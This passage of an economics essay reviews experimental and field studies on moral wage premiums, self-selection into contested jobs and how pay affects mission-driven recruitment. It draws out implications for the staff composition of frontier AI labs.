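Osiichuk's estimates are less negative than the study's conclusion. Total pay for senior executives was about 22% higher in tobacco, alcohol and gambling, which is close to the American figure. But this estimate was very imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from 11% lower pay to 68% higher pay. The estimates for the highest-paid executive and for the board were also positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. We therefore can't tell from the study whether Europe has no premium or one as large as in the United States.

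Stigma may really be weaker in Europe, though. Osiichuk found that directors in these industries sat on about as many outside boards as other directors did, and cites polls in which Europeans don't overwhelmingly dislike the industries. The alcohol group also included pubs, bars and wine shops, and few people would refuse to work for a company because it runs pubs. American executives also have more influence over their own pay than European ones, which might help them get paid extra for doing a job they dislike.

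### Lawsuits and profits

Part of the premium at tobacco companies may compensate employees for the lawsuits, which could make the work unpleasant even for someone with no moral objection to cigarettes. An executive might have to testify for weeks or worry that a huge damages award would bankrupt the company.

Novak and Bilinski reject this explanation without testing it. They point out that earlier researchers didn't list these industries among those most exposed to litigation, and they quote a statement by Imperial Tobacco that no tobacco claim against it had succeeded. But they also cite research which found that tobacco companies' frequent acquisitions of other businesses help protect their cash from lawsuits and governments. This suggests that legal risk is not minor for these companies.

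Profits are harder to rule out as an explanation. Novak and Bilinski adjusted for return on assets, a common measure of profitability, and for share-price performance. But a company that expects high profits for decades may pay generously even in an average year. Stigma can also raise profits by discouraging competitors from entering the industry. The extra pay would then result indirectly from stigma, even if no employee minded the work.

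Creating the jobs in a laboratory is the clearest way to exclude these possibilities. Schneider and colleagues set up small labour markets in which the tasks differed only in whether they were immoral, and participants doing the immoral task earned more. This shows that moral objections can raise wages, but not how much of a real tobacco salary they account for, because the stakes were small, the participants were mostly students, and the work ended with the experiment.

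### When workers choose their jobs

Workers also aren't assigned to jobs at random, which complicates every comparison between employers. Suppose a casino pays its accountant $130,000 and a hospital pays its accountant $100,000. The casino accountant's moral premium may differ from that $30,000 gap, because it depends on what the hospital would pay her. If she is better at the job and could earn $120,000 at the hospital, her premium is only $10,000. If the hospital gets its pick of accountants and would pay her only $90,000, her premium is $40,000.

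The second case is plausible. People with valuable skills can be choosy about jobs, and some will give up some pay for work they approve of. Contested employers would then end up with less able staff, and a comparison that didn't account for the difference in ability would understate the moral premium.

The economist Robert Frank studied this trade-off in 1996 using the salaries of recent Cornell University graduates. He found that a job's moral satisfaction explained more of the differences in pay than sex or human capital (education and experience) did, according to *The price of morals* (Benedict, McClough and McClough, 2006). Benedict and colleagues objected that new graduates have had little time to learn how much money they would give up for satisfying work. The graduates had also studied many subjects, which makes their salaries hard to compare.

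Frank also asked Cornell students about choosing between pairs of employers. Questions like this avoid the problem of unmeasured skill, because the same person is considering both jobs. But a student who says no to a cigarette company in a survey hasn't turned down any money.

Benedict and colleagues studied people further into their careers, using a 1998 salary survey of 440 business economists. Those at for-profit employers earned about $105,000 on average, or 38% more than those in universities, government and other nonprofit organisations. But people who join a bank may differ from people who join a university in ways that affect their pay but aren't recorded in any survey. The researchers therefore corrected for self-selection. This kind of correction estimates how likely each person was to choose one sector over the other, then uses that to adjust for unmeasured traits that affect both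 the choice and the salary.

With the correction and the other adjustments, the estimated gap grew from 38% to almost 150%. It seems unlikely that a typical university economist could have more than doubled their salary by moving to a company, so the result probably reflects the method more than a moral premium. Benedict and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which the economist John Goddeeris applied a similar correction to lawyers' pay, and the gap between the private and public sectors shrank. Estimates that can move this far in either direction aren't much use for measuring the moral premium.

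The ratings of moral satisfaction, based on undergraduates' answers, put manufacturing and retail in the lowest group, and banks and securities firms in the middle group with government. A job can score low because people think it does harm or just because it doesn't seem especially worthwhile. Higher pay in retail than in universities might therefore mean only that people accept less for work they admire, as some researchers have found at firms with better environmental ratings, and not that anyone objects to working in a shop.

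Even a perfect estimate of the premium would measure the objections of only some people. In the example of the three engineers, the $50,000 premium matched Omar's objection but gave no information about Lena's, because she stayed away. Similarly, if tobacco pays a premium of 10% or 30%, many people could still refuse to work there at double the salary.

A premium like the Swiss tobacco industry's would account for only a small part of the largest pay packages AI labs have offered to elite researchers.

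## Do people with fewer moral objections take contested jobs?

In experimental job markets, people with fewer moral objections are more likely to take contested jobs, although plenty of people with stronger objections take them too. To test this, researchers need to measure people's values before they start the job. Wage gaps between industries aren't enough, because an employer can pay extra for morally contested work without attracting a different kind of person. Schneider and colleagues set up small labour markets, tested people first and then saw who took the harmful work.

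### Paid to give bad advice

In 2017, researchers invited 240 people, mostly students, to a laboratory in Zurich and began with a game about lying. Each player learned the roll of a die and reported a number to a partner who couldn't see the die. The player earned 5 Swiss francs (about $5) plus another franc for every point reported, so reporting a six paid best. But a partner who relied on a false report earned nothing, and a UNICEF fund lost the money for one child's malaria treatment. Players chose in advance what they would report for each possible roll.

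The researchers classed 66 players as less concerned about morality because those players lied at least once for gain and never against their own interest. They classed the other 174 as more concerned, and 161 of these always told the truth.

The participants then spent 15 rounds in groups of six, bidding for work as advisers. Each adviser had a client outside the laboratory who had to pick one of ten options without knowing what each one did. Nine options earned the client a franc and paid for a malaria treatment, while the tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away. Advisers in some groups had to recommend one of the good options, while those in the others had to recommend the bad one on a form claiming that it would save the most children. Clients followed the advice 84% of the time.

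In each round, participants either stayed out or named the lowest wage they would accept, and a computer hired the lowest bidders at a single market wage. Working cost each participant 2.50 francs for a first job and 5.50 for a second, to represent effort. After each round, everyone in the group saw who had worked and what they had earned, next to their photographs.

Almost everyone bid for the honest job, with only three refusals across all the rounds. When the job was harmful, concerned participants bid 61.6% of the time and less concerned ones 90.6%. As a result, the less concerned worked in about 76% of rounds and the concerned in about 50%, a gap of 26.6 percentage points. About a fifth of the concerned participants never bid.

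Harmful work also paid about 2.60 francs a round more than honest work, where the wage settled near 2.90 francs. Neither gap shrank over the 15 rounds, and the wage gap grew, even though people who stayed out could see how much the others were earning.

Even so, the filtering was only partial. If the harmful markets had the same mix of people as the whole sample, less concerned participants made up about 28% of the candidates and 37% of those working in a typical round. More than half of the people giving bad advice had been completely honest in the lying game.

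The lying game also closely resembles the job. Someone who won't deceive a partner at a charity's expense probably won't want to deceive a client at the same charity's expense. The experiment therefore shows that people behave fairly consistently in two similar situations, which is weaker than showing that a general moral trait decides which employers they would work for.

Schneider and colleagues registered this experiment only in 2020, three years after running it, so the registration can't show that they had chosen their analysis in advance. They did register their hypotheses and analysis before their next experiment, which produced much the same pattern.

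### When refusing doesn't reduce the harm

Staying out of the advice market could prevent some harm, because a client got no bad advice if the job stayed empty. So both Maya, who cares only about how much harm is done, and Tom, who objects to taking part, would have had a reason to refuse.

In 2023, Schneider and colleagues ran a new 354-person experiment that separated the two motives. In the harmful job, workers had to select a false statement, that gun violence is an uncommon cause of death among American minors, which the researchers would later show to people in the United States. They also had to move money from Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against them. A worker could move 0.60 francs, or give up 0.20 francs of their own earnings and move only 0.40.

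Other groups bid for a good job that was the reverse of this one. Workers either selected the true statement and moved 0.40 francs from the NRA to Everytown, or gave up 0.20 francs of their own to move 0.60. The remaining groups bid for a neutral version with no consequences.

Each group had exactly four of these jobs per round. If too few people were willing to do them, computerised workers took the rest and never chose the less harmful option. A person could therefore reduce the harm only by taking the job and choosing that option. Maya should have found the harmful job just as attractive as the good one, since either would let her shift the same amount of money towards Everytown at the same cost to herself.

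Concerned participants avoided the harmful job anyway. The table shows how often each group bid and how often they worked, averaged over 12 rounds:

| Job | Concerned: bid | Less concerned: bid | Concerned: worked | Less concerned: worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 79% | 97% | 44% | 65% |
| Good | 96% | 98% | 59% | 64% |
| Neutral | 98% | 97% | 59% | 67% |

Less concerned participants were employed in the harmful job more often than concerned participants, by 21.5 points. The gaps for the good and neutral jobs were small enough to be due to chance. Less concerned participants worked about equally often whatever the job was, so the sorting came from concerned people holding back. When concerned people did bid for the harmful job, they asked for 1.98 francs on average, compared with 1.13 from the less concerned.

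One participant asked to leave the session on moral grounds, giving up substantial earnings despite knowing that leaving wouldn't change the final donations.

The results don't depend much on where the researchers drew the line between the two groups. People who had lied on four or five of the six possible rolls worked in the harmful job 31 percentage points more often than people who had always been honest. For those who had lied only once, the difference was 8 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

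But the measure may depend on who is harmed. The lying game was nearly the same as in 2017, except that a successful lie now moved a donation from Everytown to the NRA. The share of participants classed as less concerned rose from 28% to 54%. The students may have changed in six years, or people may be more willing to lie when the victim is a gun-safety campaign rather than a child with malaria. If the second explanation is right, someone's honesty in one setting may not reliably predict how they'd feel about working on AI.

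The harmful job again paid about 0.55 francs a round more than the good job. The gap narrowed in the early rounds and then held steady. Over the last five rounds, harmful work paid about 0.95 francs, nearly 1.6 times as much as good work. The good job paid no less than the neutral one, and concerned people weren't especially drawn to it, although the theory predicted they would be.

### Harmful work brought out more effort to limit harm

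The researchers also expected workers in the good job to pay the 0.20 francs more often, because more of them would be people who cared. Instead, workers paid it about 34% of the time in the harmful job and 17% in the good job, a difference of 17.2 points. Other participants couldn't see who had paid, so it's hard to explain this as an attempt to impress them.

The harmful job attracted a less scrupulous group, but that group made more sacrifices than the people doing good work. This weighs against the claim that contested work becomes more harmful because of who takes it.

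Schneider and colleagues suggest three explanations, but stress that they came up with them after seeing the results. The first is an income effect, in which people who earn more can more easily afford to do the right thing. The second is moral cleansing, in which people who have accepted a dirty job pay to feel better about themselves. The third is moral licensing, in which people who are already doing good work feel entitled to keep the money.

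There is some evidence for the income effect. Workers paid the 0.20 francs more often when the market wage was higher, with an increase of about 13 points for a doubling of the wage. After the researchers adjusted for wages, the difference between the harmful and good jobs shrank from 17.2 points to 9.9, a gap that could be due to chance. The experiment wasn't designed to test the other two explanations, though either might account for the remaining difference.

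However, the researchers didn't set the wages at random. Concerned people ask for higher wages and more often pay to limit the harm, so a group with many of them will tend to have both a high wage and many workers who pay to limit the harm. Wages and good behaviour could therefore rise together even if higher pay made nobody more generous. A cleaner test would be to give some workers an unexpected bonus and see whether they behaved differently.

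People may also feel more responsible for harm they are causing than for extra good they could do. Both options were worth the same amount of money to the campaigns, but reducing your own donation to the NRA may feel more urgent than increasing a donation to Everytown.

Participants seem to have behaved differently because the job was different, not because of hidden differences between the people who took each job. The researchers compared how everyone in the two kinds of market behaved when they worked. The difference in behavior remained whether the researchers assumed that the 13 people who never got the harmful job would always have paid or would never have paid.

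People's values still mattered within each job. Across the harmful and good jobs together, concerned workers paid the 0.20 francs for the less harmful choice 40% of the time, and less concerned workers 16%. If the harmful market attracted the same mix of candidates as the whole sample, sorting raised the less concerned share from about 54% of candidates to 63% of workers. At those rates, this shift would make the less harmful choice only about 2 points less frequent, compared with the 17-point difference between the jobs. Stronger sorting would have a larger effect.

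The job remained harmful despite the workers' sacrifices. They chose the more harmful option about two thirds of the time, and even those who paid still moved money to the NRA.

### What the students said about real employers

Several days before the 2017 laboratory session, participants answered an online survey about how willing they would be to work for 26 well-known companies and charities, and in the 20 Swiss industries from the wage study. These questions came first, before anything about morality. The students who rated the industries for the wage study also rated the companies and charities on the same scale. Marlboro scored 0.54 and the Red Cross −0.81.

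The concerned and less concerned participants gave similar answers about employers with neutral ratings, but their answers diverged as the ratings moved away from neutral. Based on the fitted relationship, concerned participants would score about half a point lower than less concerned ones on the five-point willingness scale for an employer with Marlboro's rating, and about a third of a point higher for one with the Red Cross's rating.

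The survey helps answer the objection that the lying game is too much like the job, because its participants weren't choosing whether to lie. But the differences are modest. Concerned participants were about a third of a step less willing than the others to work in an industry rated the same as weapons manufacturing.

Less concerned participants also disliked immoral industries. Their willingness to work in an industry rated as immoral as weapons was about two thirds of a step lower than for a neutral industry, compared with nearly a whole step lower among concerned participants. Most of the dislike was therefore common to both groups.

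As in Frank's survey at Cornell, the students had nothing at stake when they gave these answers. Still, those who had worked more often in the harmful advice job said they were more willing to work for immoral employers, which suggests that the answers had some connection to behavior. To find out whether such answers predict careers, researchers have to wait a few years, as some in Frankfurt did.

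### Who goes into finance

*Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (Gill, Heinz and colleagues, 2020) followed business and economics students from university into their first permanent jobs. In 2013, the researchers asked 265 students at Goethe University Frankfurt how much they could imagine working in each of 14 industries. The students then played a trust game for real money. One player received 8 euros and could send any part of it to another player. The researchers tripled whatever was sent, and the second player decided how much to return. The researchers measured trustworthiness by the share returned.

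The students keenest on finance returned 16.6% on average in the game, compared with 24.4% for those least interested. By early 2020, the researchers knew 221 students' first permanent jobs. The 75 who had gone into finance had returned 14.8%, compared with 22.7% for the 146 who had gone elsewhere. The difference was almost as large after adjusting for age, sex and scores on a reasoning test.

Stated interest predicted actual jobs quite well. About 55% of the most interested students started in finance, compared with 15% of the least interested. This partly supports surveys like the one in Zurich, though Frankfurt's finance students had also spent years taking relevant courses and internships.

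Some students had already done finance internships before the game, which might have made them less trustworthy. Gill and colleagues checked this by excluding everyone who had worked in finance by 2013, and the gap between future finance workers and the rest grew from about 8 points to 12. Unlike experiments on bank culture, which test whether the workplace changes people, this result shows a difference that existed before the students worked in finance.

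The difference persisted even among the 83 students who had given finance the highest possible rating. Those whose first job was in finance had returned 11.7%, while the others had returned 20.8%. Employers evidently didn't screen out the less trustworthy applicants. It is less clear whether employers preferred them, because some of the more trustworthy students may have changed their minds or accepted better offers elsewhere. *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry*, the published version of the research, also reports that students eager to work in finance were less willing to cooperate.

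This kind of sorting may have little to do with moral objections. The Swiss public rated banking as morally neutral, so few of the more trustworthy students in Frankfurt are likely to have avoided it because they thought it was wrong. Future finance workers rated the importance of income at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the others, and they also cared more about benefits. They may resemble the traders in the earlier example. A lab could attract such people even if nobody thought its work was wrong.

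The study can't show that pay caused the sorting, because all the students faced the same labour market. Banks differ from other employers in more than salary, and the researchers didn't test whether the gap disappears among students who value income equally. They also found no similar gap for students who went into consulting or auditing.

When few people switch industries, the makeup of a staff depends heavily on who joins, so differences at entry can last a long time. Fewer than 4% of the Frankfurt graduates had moved into or out of finance after about three years of work, and Gill and colleagues cite research finding that 80% of people who start in finance are still there ten years later.

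### Where advisers with misconduct records go

People can also sort themselves among employers within an industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) examined the records of about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. It counted regulatory offences, criminal offences and disputes settled in the customer's favour as misconduct. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

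Firms often got rid of advisers who committed misconduct. Within a year of the misconduct, 48% had left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52% among leavers with no recent misconduct.

Egan and colleagues compared financial advisers with recent misconduct to others who had left the same firm at the same time. The advisers with misconduct joined firms that employed more people with misconduct records and paid almost $15,000 a year less. Firms with more misconduct were also less likely to dismiss someone for a new offence, which would make them attractive to anyone planning to commit one.

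So an employer can end up with less scrupulous staff while paying less than its competitors. The likely reason is that firms that cared about their reputations didn't want these advisers, which left them with fewer choices. This mechanism depends on firms differing in how much misconduct they tolerate, whereas in the Zurich experiments concerned people chose to stay away.

AI labs could sort people in a similar way if the labs differed in their attitude to risk. A researcher who wanted to move fast might suit one lab and a more cautious colleague another, even at the same salary. The comparison is loose because an adviser's misconduct goes on a public record, while a researcher's attitude to catastrophic risk usually doesn't.

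### How far this carries over to AI researchers

None of these studies included AI researchers. The biggest difference is that AI researchers disagree about whether their work is harmful, whereas only 11.6% of participants in the gun experiment thought it ethical to increase donations to the NRA at Everytown's expense. Many people at frontier labs think they are doing good, which makes them more like the participants who bid for the good job. Among those participants, moral concern made no clear difference to who worked.

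The findings therefore apply best to people who already believe that building frontier AI is wrong. The gun experiment suggests that many of them would be reluctant to join a lab even if someone more reckless would take the job instead, and even if they could make things slightly better from inside. It gives much less reason to think that people like Carlsmith, who worries about AI and thinks his job helps, would avoid labs.

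Participants also knew exactly what harm they would do. In AI, people have to judge the danger for themselves, so a lab could end up with staff who are as conscientious as everyone else but think a catastrophe is unlikely. A game about lying wouldn't detect this. The lab would still have fewer safety-minded staff, because an honest person who sees little danger has little reason to make sacrifices to reduce it.

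The experimental jobs required people to lie, and most AI research doesn't. Some participants may have objected more to signing a false statement than to the harm it caused. Someone who would never deceive a client might be comfortable improving a model that other people could misuse years later. The experimental jobs also gave workers little opportunity to limit harm, and in the gun experiment a worker could reduce the transfer by only a third. A researcher who expected to prevent a large part of the danger might feel differently about taking the job.

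The experiments' small stakes make it hard to predict how much sorting would remain at very high salaries. Refusing every harmful job in the advice experiment cost a participant roughly 45 francs, while turning down a lab can cost a researcher hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which might overcome many objections. But the harm in the experiment was also small, since one malaria treatment cost about a franc, whereas some AI researchers think human extinction is at stake. The experiments don't show whether people would give more weight to the higher pay or the greater harm.

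The short length of the experiments is a greater limitation than their use of students. Many AI researchers are recent graduates, and in the Frankfurt study, behaviour at university was related to jobs several years later. But twelve or fifteen rounds in one afternoon can't show what happens after someone has made friends at work, bought a house on the salary or watched the company break a promise.

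The Zurich markets probably also filtered people more strongly than a lab's hiring does, because the computer hired whoever asked for the least pay. Schneider and colleagues varied how harmful the work was and let the bids set the wage. They didn't raise the wage for the same harmful job to see who would join, which would have been the closest test of what a lab's pay rise does.

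## Does higher pay drive away people who join for a mission?

The Zurich experiments varied the job and let the wage adjust. Researchers in Mexico and Uganda each advertised a real job at different rates of pay and recorded who applied. A third team, in Zambia, varied the career prospects on the poster instead of the pay. All three jobs served poor communities, so the risk was that better rewards would attract people who cared less about the work. Only the Ugandan experiment found clear evidence of this. In Mexico, higher pay attracted applicants who scored slightly higher on commitment, and in Zambia, hiring panels chose equally committed people from both groups of applicants.

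### Who applies

In 2011, Mexico's federal government set out to hire 350 community development agents for 167 of its most deprived municipalities, many of them troubled by drug cartels. The agents would report which public services people lacked. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied the recruitment drive, in which the wage varied at random across 106 recruitment sites. The job paid 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 sites and 3,750 at the other 41. A total of 2,254 people took a three-hour exam that measured reasoning, personality and *public service motivation*, a questionnaire scale covering qualities such as compassion, civic duty and self-sacrifice.

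The higher wage attracted more able applicants. Their previous jobs had paid about 820 pesos a month more than those of applicants at the low-wage sites, and they scored half a point higher on a 12-question reasoning test. They also scored slightly higher on public service motivation, though the evidence for this weakens after correcting for the number of traits tested. But about 51% of them had done charity work in the previous year, compared with about 60% of applicants at the low-wage sites. The two groups volunteered at about the same rate.

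Applicants filled in the questionnaire while trying to get a job, and higher pay gives people more reason to exaggerate their devotion. Dal Bó and colleagues found no pattern in the answers that suggested this, and the applicants had signed an honour code. Still, the one clear drop was in past behaviour, which is harder to exaggerate than an opinion about compassion.

The Zambian government created a new health worker post in 2010, with two vacancies in each of 167 rural communities. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly divided 48 districts into two groups. Posters in one group advertised a route to becoming a nurse or clinical officer, with the slogan "gain skills and boost your career". Posters in the other group emphasized serving the community. Neither poster mentioned a wage, and the people hired through each had similar expectations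 about pay, so the experiment tests the appeal of career advancement more than of pay.

Among the 1,585 applicants interviewed, those from the career districts had better exam results, and 25% of them hoped to reach a higher-ranked medical job, compared with 19% elsewhere. They scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on *prosociality*, which here means wanting to stay in the community and seeing its interests as one's own. According to the paper's summary, career opportunities attracted less prosocial applicants, but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

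The Ugandan result is less ambiguous. In 2012, the development organisation BRAC was recruiting women as village promoters, a job that combined health work with commercial activity. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied what women heard they could earn before they decided whether to apply. Among 4,863 potential applicants, higher advertised earnings brought in 36% more applications and made BRAC more likely to fill each vacancy, but they also discouraged the most prosocial women from applying.

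### Why higher pay can attract more committed people

In the earlier example of a lab with a mission, every candidate could earn the same amount elsewhere, so a raise could only add people who cared less about the mission. Dal Bó and colleagues let outside pay vary between candidates. In their model, a person takes a public job if the wage plus the value they place on public service exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. People who could earn more elsewhere may also value public service more.

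Suppose Pedro could earn $350 a month elsewhere and values public service at $20, so he would take a public job for $330. Elena could earn $480 and values public service at $60, so she would need $420. A wage of $375 attracts only Pedro, while $500 attracts both and raises the average commitment of applicants. Higher pay has this effect only if outside pay rises faster than commitment from one person to the next. If Elena valued public service at $200, she would need just $280 and would have applied at the lower wage.

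The model fits the Mexican results, but the researchers didn't measure how earning power relates to commitment in the whole population. It is also unclear whether the two go together among AI researchers. High pay would help labs recruit committed people if those with the best offers had also thought hardest about the dangers, but would hurt if they had spent their careers pursuing the best offers.

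### Who gets the job

Mexico's recruiters offered jobs at random to applicants who passed a minimum score on the reasoning test, so the experiment doesn't show whom a choosier employer would have hired from the same pool. About 43% of the people selected at the low wage took the job, compared with 58% at the high wage. Much of that gap came from people recruiters couldn't reach by telephone, some of whom may have found other work. Public service motivation made no clear difference to who accepted.

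The higher wage raised acceptance most where the job was least attractive. When the posting was more than 200 kilometres from home, only about a quarter of the candidates reached accepted the low wage, while about 80% accepted the high one. The extra pay was a compensating differential for the distance. The result also shows that an employer can pay people to accept a serious drawback without obviously lowering applicants' commitment, at least when the drawback is distance and not a moral objection.

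In Zambia, a five-person panel in each community chose the new staff. An applicant with no outstanding qualities had about a 9% chance of selection. Ranking in the top three on exam results raised this chance by 15 to 19 percentage points, and ranking in the top three on prosociality raised it by 3 to 7. The chosen staff had exactly the same average prosociality in the two groups of districts, but those in the career districts had better exam results. If the panels had chosen at random, staff in the career districts would have been slightly less prosocial than those in the other districts.

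The panels chose mainly for ability but also got committed workers, which Ashraf and colleagues explain by what able people give up to take the job. Suppose the job is worth $300 a month to anyone who takes it (the numbers are invented). A farmer who makes $250 might apply for the money alone, but a skilled trader who makes $500 will apply only if helping her neighbours is worth more than $200 a month to her. A panel that picks the most able applicant therefore gets the trader, who is also committed.

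Now suppose better career prospects make the job worth $400. An even more able trader, who makes $600, will apply if she values the work at more than $200. The panel can instead hire her, who is more able and no less committed. Less committed people will now apply too, but they are mostly less able, so the panel passes over them.

### Who stays and does the job well

Everyone hired in Zambia went through the same year of training and learned the same facts about promotion. By the end, the two groups saw the job's benefits in much the same way. Later differences in their work should therefore reflect who was hired rather than what they had been promised.

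Over the next 18 months, the staff whom the career posters had attracted made 29% more household visits than the other group and organised nearly twice as many community meetings, while reporting similar working hours. The number of women giving birth at a health centre rose by about 30% more in their districts than in the others. About 16% of young children there were underweight, compared with 21% elsewhere, although this difference is less certain. These ambitious recruits were no more likely to leave within 18 months. By 2019, only five of the original 307 staff across both groups had applied for higher professional training.

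The two groups of hires were equally prosocial, so these results show that abler people of equal commitment do better work, not that people who care less do. In Uganda, higher pay did drive prosocial applicants away. This was harmful because the most socially motivated women stayed longer and performed better, according to Deserranno. The Mexican experiment was about recruitment, so it can't show which pattern is more common.

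Money might also weaken the motivation of people already in the job, which economists call *crowding out*. The Zambian study was deliberately designed to exclude this effect. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues tested several ways of improving the work of agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone in *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*. Financial incentives and community monitoring made a difference, with limited crowding out, while changes to recruitment gave disappointing results. The limited crowding out is mildly reassuring for employers who pay well, but advisers in a poor country are in a very different position from a researcher with millions of dollars in shares.

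### What applicants infer from the wage

Deserranno attributes the Ugandan result to women treating the pay as information about the job, which was new to their villages and which they had little else to judge by. In a separate experiment, 6,845 women heard about different earnings and then gave their impressions of the job. Those who heard about higher pay thought the job did less for the community, and the prosocial women among them, who cared most about that, lost interest.

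Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in Zambia. When the new staff arrived for training, Ashraf and colleagues gave each of them 50 beans to divide among cards describing the benefits of the job. Staff from the career districts put 40% of their beans on serving the community, compared with 44% for the others, though both groups still ranked it first. The promised careers were in the health ministry, so staff could pursue ambition and service together, whereas a sales commission gives a different impression of the job.

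Higher pay can drive someone away like this only if it lowers the value they place on the lab's mission by more than the raise. Suppose Grace could earn $300,000 elsewhere and values a lab's mission at $100,000, so she would join for $200,000. The lab raises its offer from $220,000 to $260,000, and she concludes that it has become an ordinary company. If the mission is now worth only $30,000 to her, she needs $270,000 and turns the lab down. But if the lab had raised its offer to $400,000, she would have accepted even if she no longer valued the mission at all.

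So at the salaries frontier labs pay, disappointment with the mission probably won't keep many people away. High pay would do that only if they took it as a sign that the work is harmful. If Grace took a $400,000 offer as proof that the lab was racing its rivals, and so put the moral cost of working there at $150,000, she would need $450,000 to accept and would turn the offer down.

Applicants to AI labs also know much more about the employer than applicants for a new post in a Ugandan village do. People who have read a lab's safety policies and talked to its former staff have less need to guess its motives from a salary. They would learn the most from a raise that breaks a pattern, such as when a lab that had asked people to accept less pay for the sake of its mission starts outbidding everyone.

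### Honest officials in Denmark, dishonest ones in India

Two studies of students suggest that the character of the people a job attracts depends on how much money they can make in it compared with other jobs. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) gave Indian students a simple task on which they could cheat. The students who cheated were more likely to want government jobs, and the more prosocial students were less likely to. They also found that cheating on the same task predicted corrupt behaviour among serving officials.

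*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2015) found the reverse in Denmark. The more honest Danes preferred public service, while the dishonest ones cared more about money and preferred private companies, which paid better.

Both results make sense if dishonest people tend to follow the money. In Denmark, which has very little corruption, officials earn little beyond their salaries. Where officials can take bribes, the same kind of job may be worth far more to someone willing to take them. If so, government work itself neither attracts nor repels dishonest people, and Denmark benefits from paying its officials less than companies do. The American Economic Association's *You can't buy honesty* (2019) suggests, based on the Danish study, that modest pay may be part of the reason the country's public service is so honest.

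Neither study raised salaries at random, and India and Denmark differ in many ways besides bribery. But the Danish pattern resembles the one in Frankfurt, where students who went into finance were less trustworthy and cared more about income. Together, these findings make it plausible that the best-paying employers in a labour market, such as frontier labs, hire a disproportionate share of the people who care most about money, and that some of these people are less honest than average.

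That alone would not mean fewer safety-minded staff, since someone can be greedy and still afraid of AI. Dishonesty would matter more directly in some jobs, such as reporting safety test results that might delay a product.

### What people give up to work for a good employer

If committed people accept less pay, an employer with a good cause should be able to hire more cheaply. Hedblom, Hickman and List tested this in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* by setting up a firm, recruiting more than 1,100 job seekers, and telling some of them that the work had a social purpose. Advertising the purpose attracted 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% raise would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work.

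Purpose and pay also had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, which is the opposite of what happened in Uganda. The results may differ because Hedblom and colleagues told applicants about the social purpose directly, so the applicants had less reason to infer it from the wage.

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* describes two experiments in online job markets. In one, people asked for 44% less money for the same short job after learning that the employer was socially responsible. In the other, the average request fell only slightly, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. If top AI researchers respond the same way, a lab with a good reputation would have its biggest advantage in hiring the people its rivals most want.

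A good cause can also make people behave worse. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports a field experiment with more than 1,500 workers, in which 24% more shirked their main duties when the firm introduced a charitable element. The researchers attribute this to moral licensing, which might also explain why people doing the good job in the gun experiment made fewer sacrifices. A lab that constantly tells its staff how responsible it is might get less caution from them than it expects.

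These jobs were short and the sums were small. The best evidence on whole careers comes from *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2025), which linked Swedish employment records to measures of how environmentally sustainable each employer was. An earlier version estimated that pay was about 10% lower in the more sustainable sectors. *Workers will accept lower pay at environmentally sustainable firms* (Clark, 2023) put the gap at 9% to 15% for similar people doing the same job, and reported that it had widened since 2001. The gap is larger for people with strong cognitive skills.

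The researchers also followed people who changed jobs, which makes it less likely that sustainable firms pay less only because their staff are less able. They found that better work-life balance and career prospects were unlikely to explain the pay gap. They were still revising the paper in July 2026. As with tobacco, though, oil and mining companies could pay more because their profits are high.

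Even if values explain the whole pay gap, wind farm workers could be accepting less because they believe in the mission, or oil rig workers could be requiring more because they have moral objections to the work. The Swiss wages have the same ambiguity. So would a pay gap between a frontier lab and a safety charity, which would also include scarcity rents, the extra pay that rare skills command.

The widening gap suggests that talented people increasingly care what their employer does. If that is also true in AI, a lab that loses its good reputation will have to pay more for the same people, and the Swedish figures suggest that the most skilled will be the most expensive to win back. But a wage discount of about 10% is small compared with how much more AI labs can pay than most other employers.

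### When a lab's pay would dilute its staff

As in the earlier example of 400 candidates, raises lower the share of committed staff mainly when a lab that used to pay less than other employers catches up with them, because accepting the job then no longer shows commitment. Most frontier labs passed that point long ago.

The Zambian result depends on a condition that probably fails at these labs. Able people had to give up more than others to become health workers, and Ashraf and colleagues consider this the most important requirement for finding the same effect elsewhere. Without it, they note, everyone with high ability would apply, whatever their motives. Suppose a lab offers a star researcher $5 million a year and her best alternative outside AI is $2 million. She gives up nothing by joining, so the lab can't infer her commitment from her acceptance. The Zambian panels also got commitment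 when they selected for skill, but a lab that picks the most skilled few from thousands of such applicants gets only the skill.

Someone with offers from several labs can still give up money by choosing one that pays less, so Anthropic's refusal to match some rivals' offers could act as a filter. But it would select people who prefer Anthropic to its rivals, not people who have doubts about the whole industry.

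A lab could try to replace the lost test with interviews about values. How well this works depends on who the pay attracts as well as how good the interviewers are. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 applicants are safety-minded, and its interviews pass 80% of them and 50% of everyone else. Of the 590 people who pass, 41% are safety-minded, up from 30% of applicants. If a large raise then brings in another 1,000 applicants who aren't safety-minded, the same interviews pass 1,090 people, of whom 22% are safety-minded. That is a smaller share than the lab would have expected from choosing at random among its original applicants.

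The studies give mixed grounds for confidence in such interviews. The Zambian panels slightly favoured prosocial applicants, but three of their five members came from the local health committee and may well have known the candidates, whereas lab interviewers usually don't. Hanna and Wang found that in India, picking the ablest applicants wouldn't have reduced the pool's average tendency towards corruption. Screening for other traits might have helped, but explicit measures, such as questions about attitudes to corruption, predicted little about conduct. A task in which people could cheat without thinking of it as a test of their values did predict conduct.

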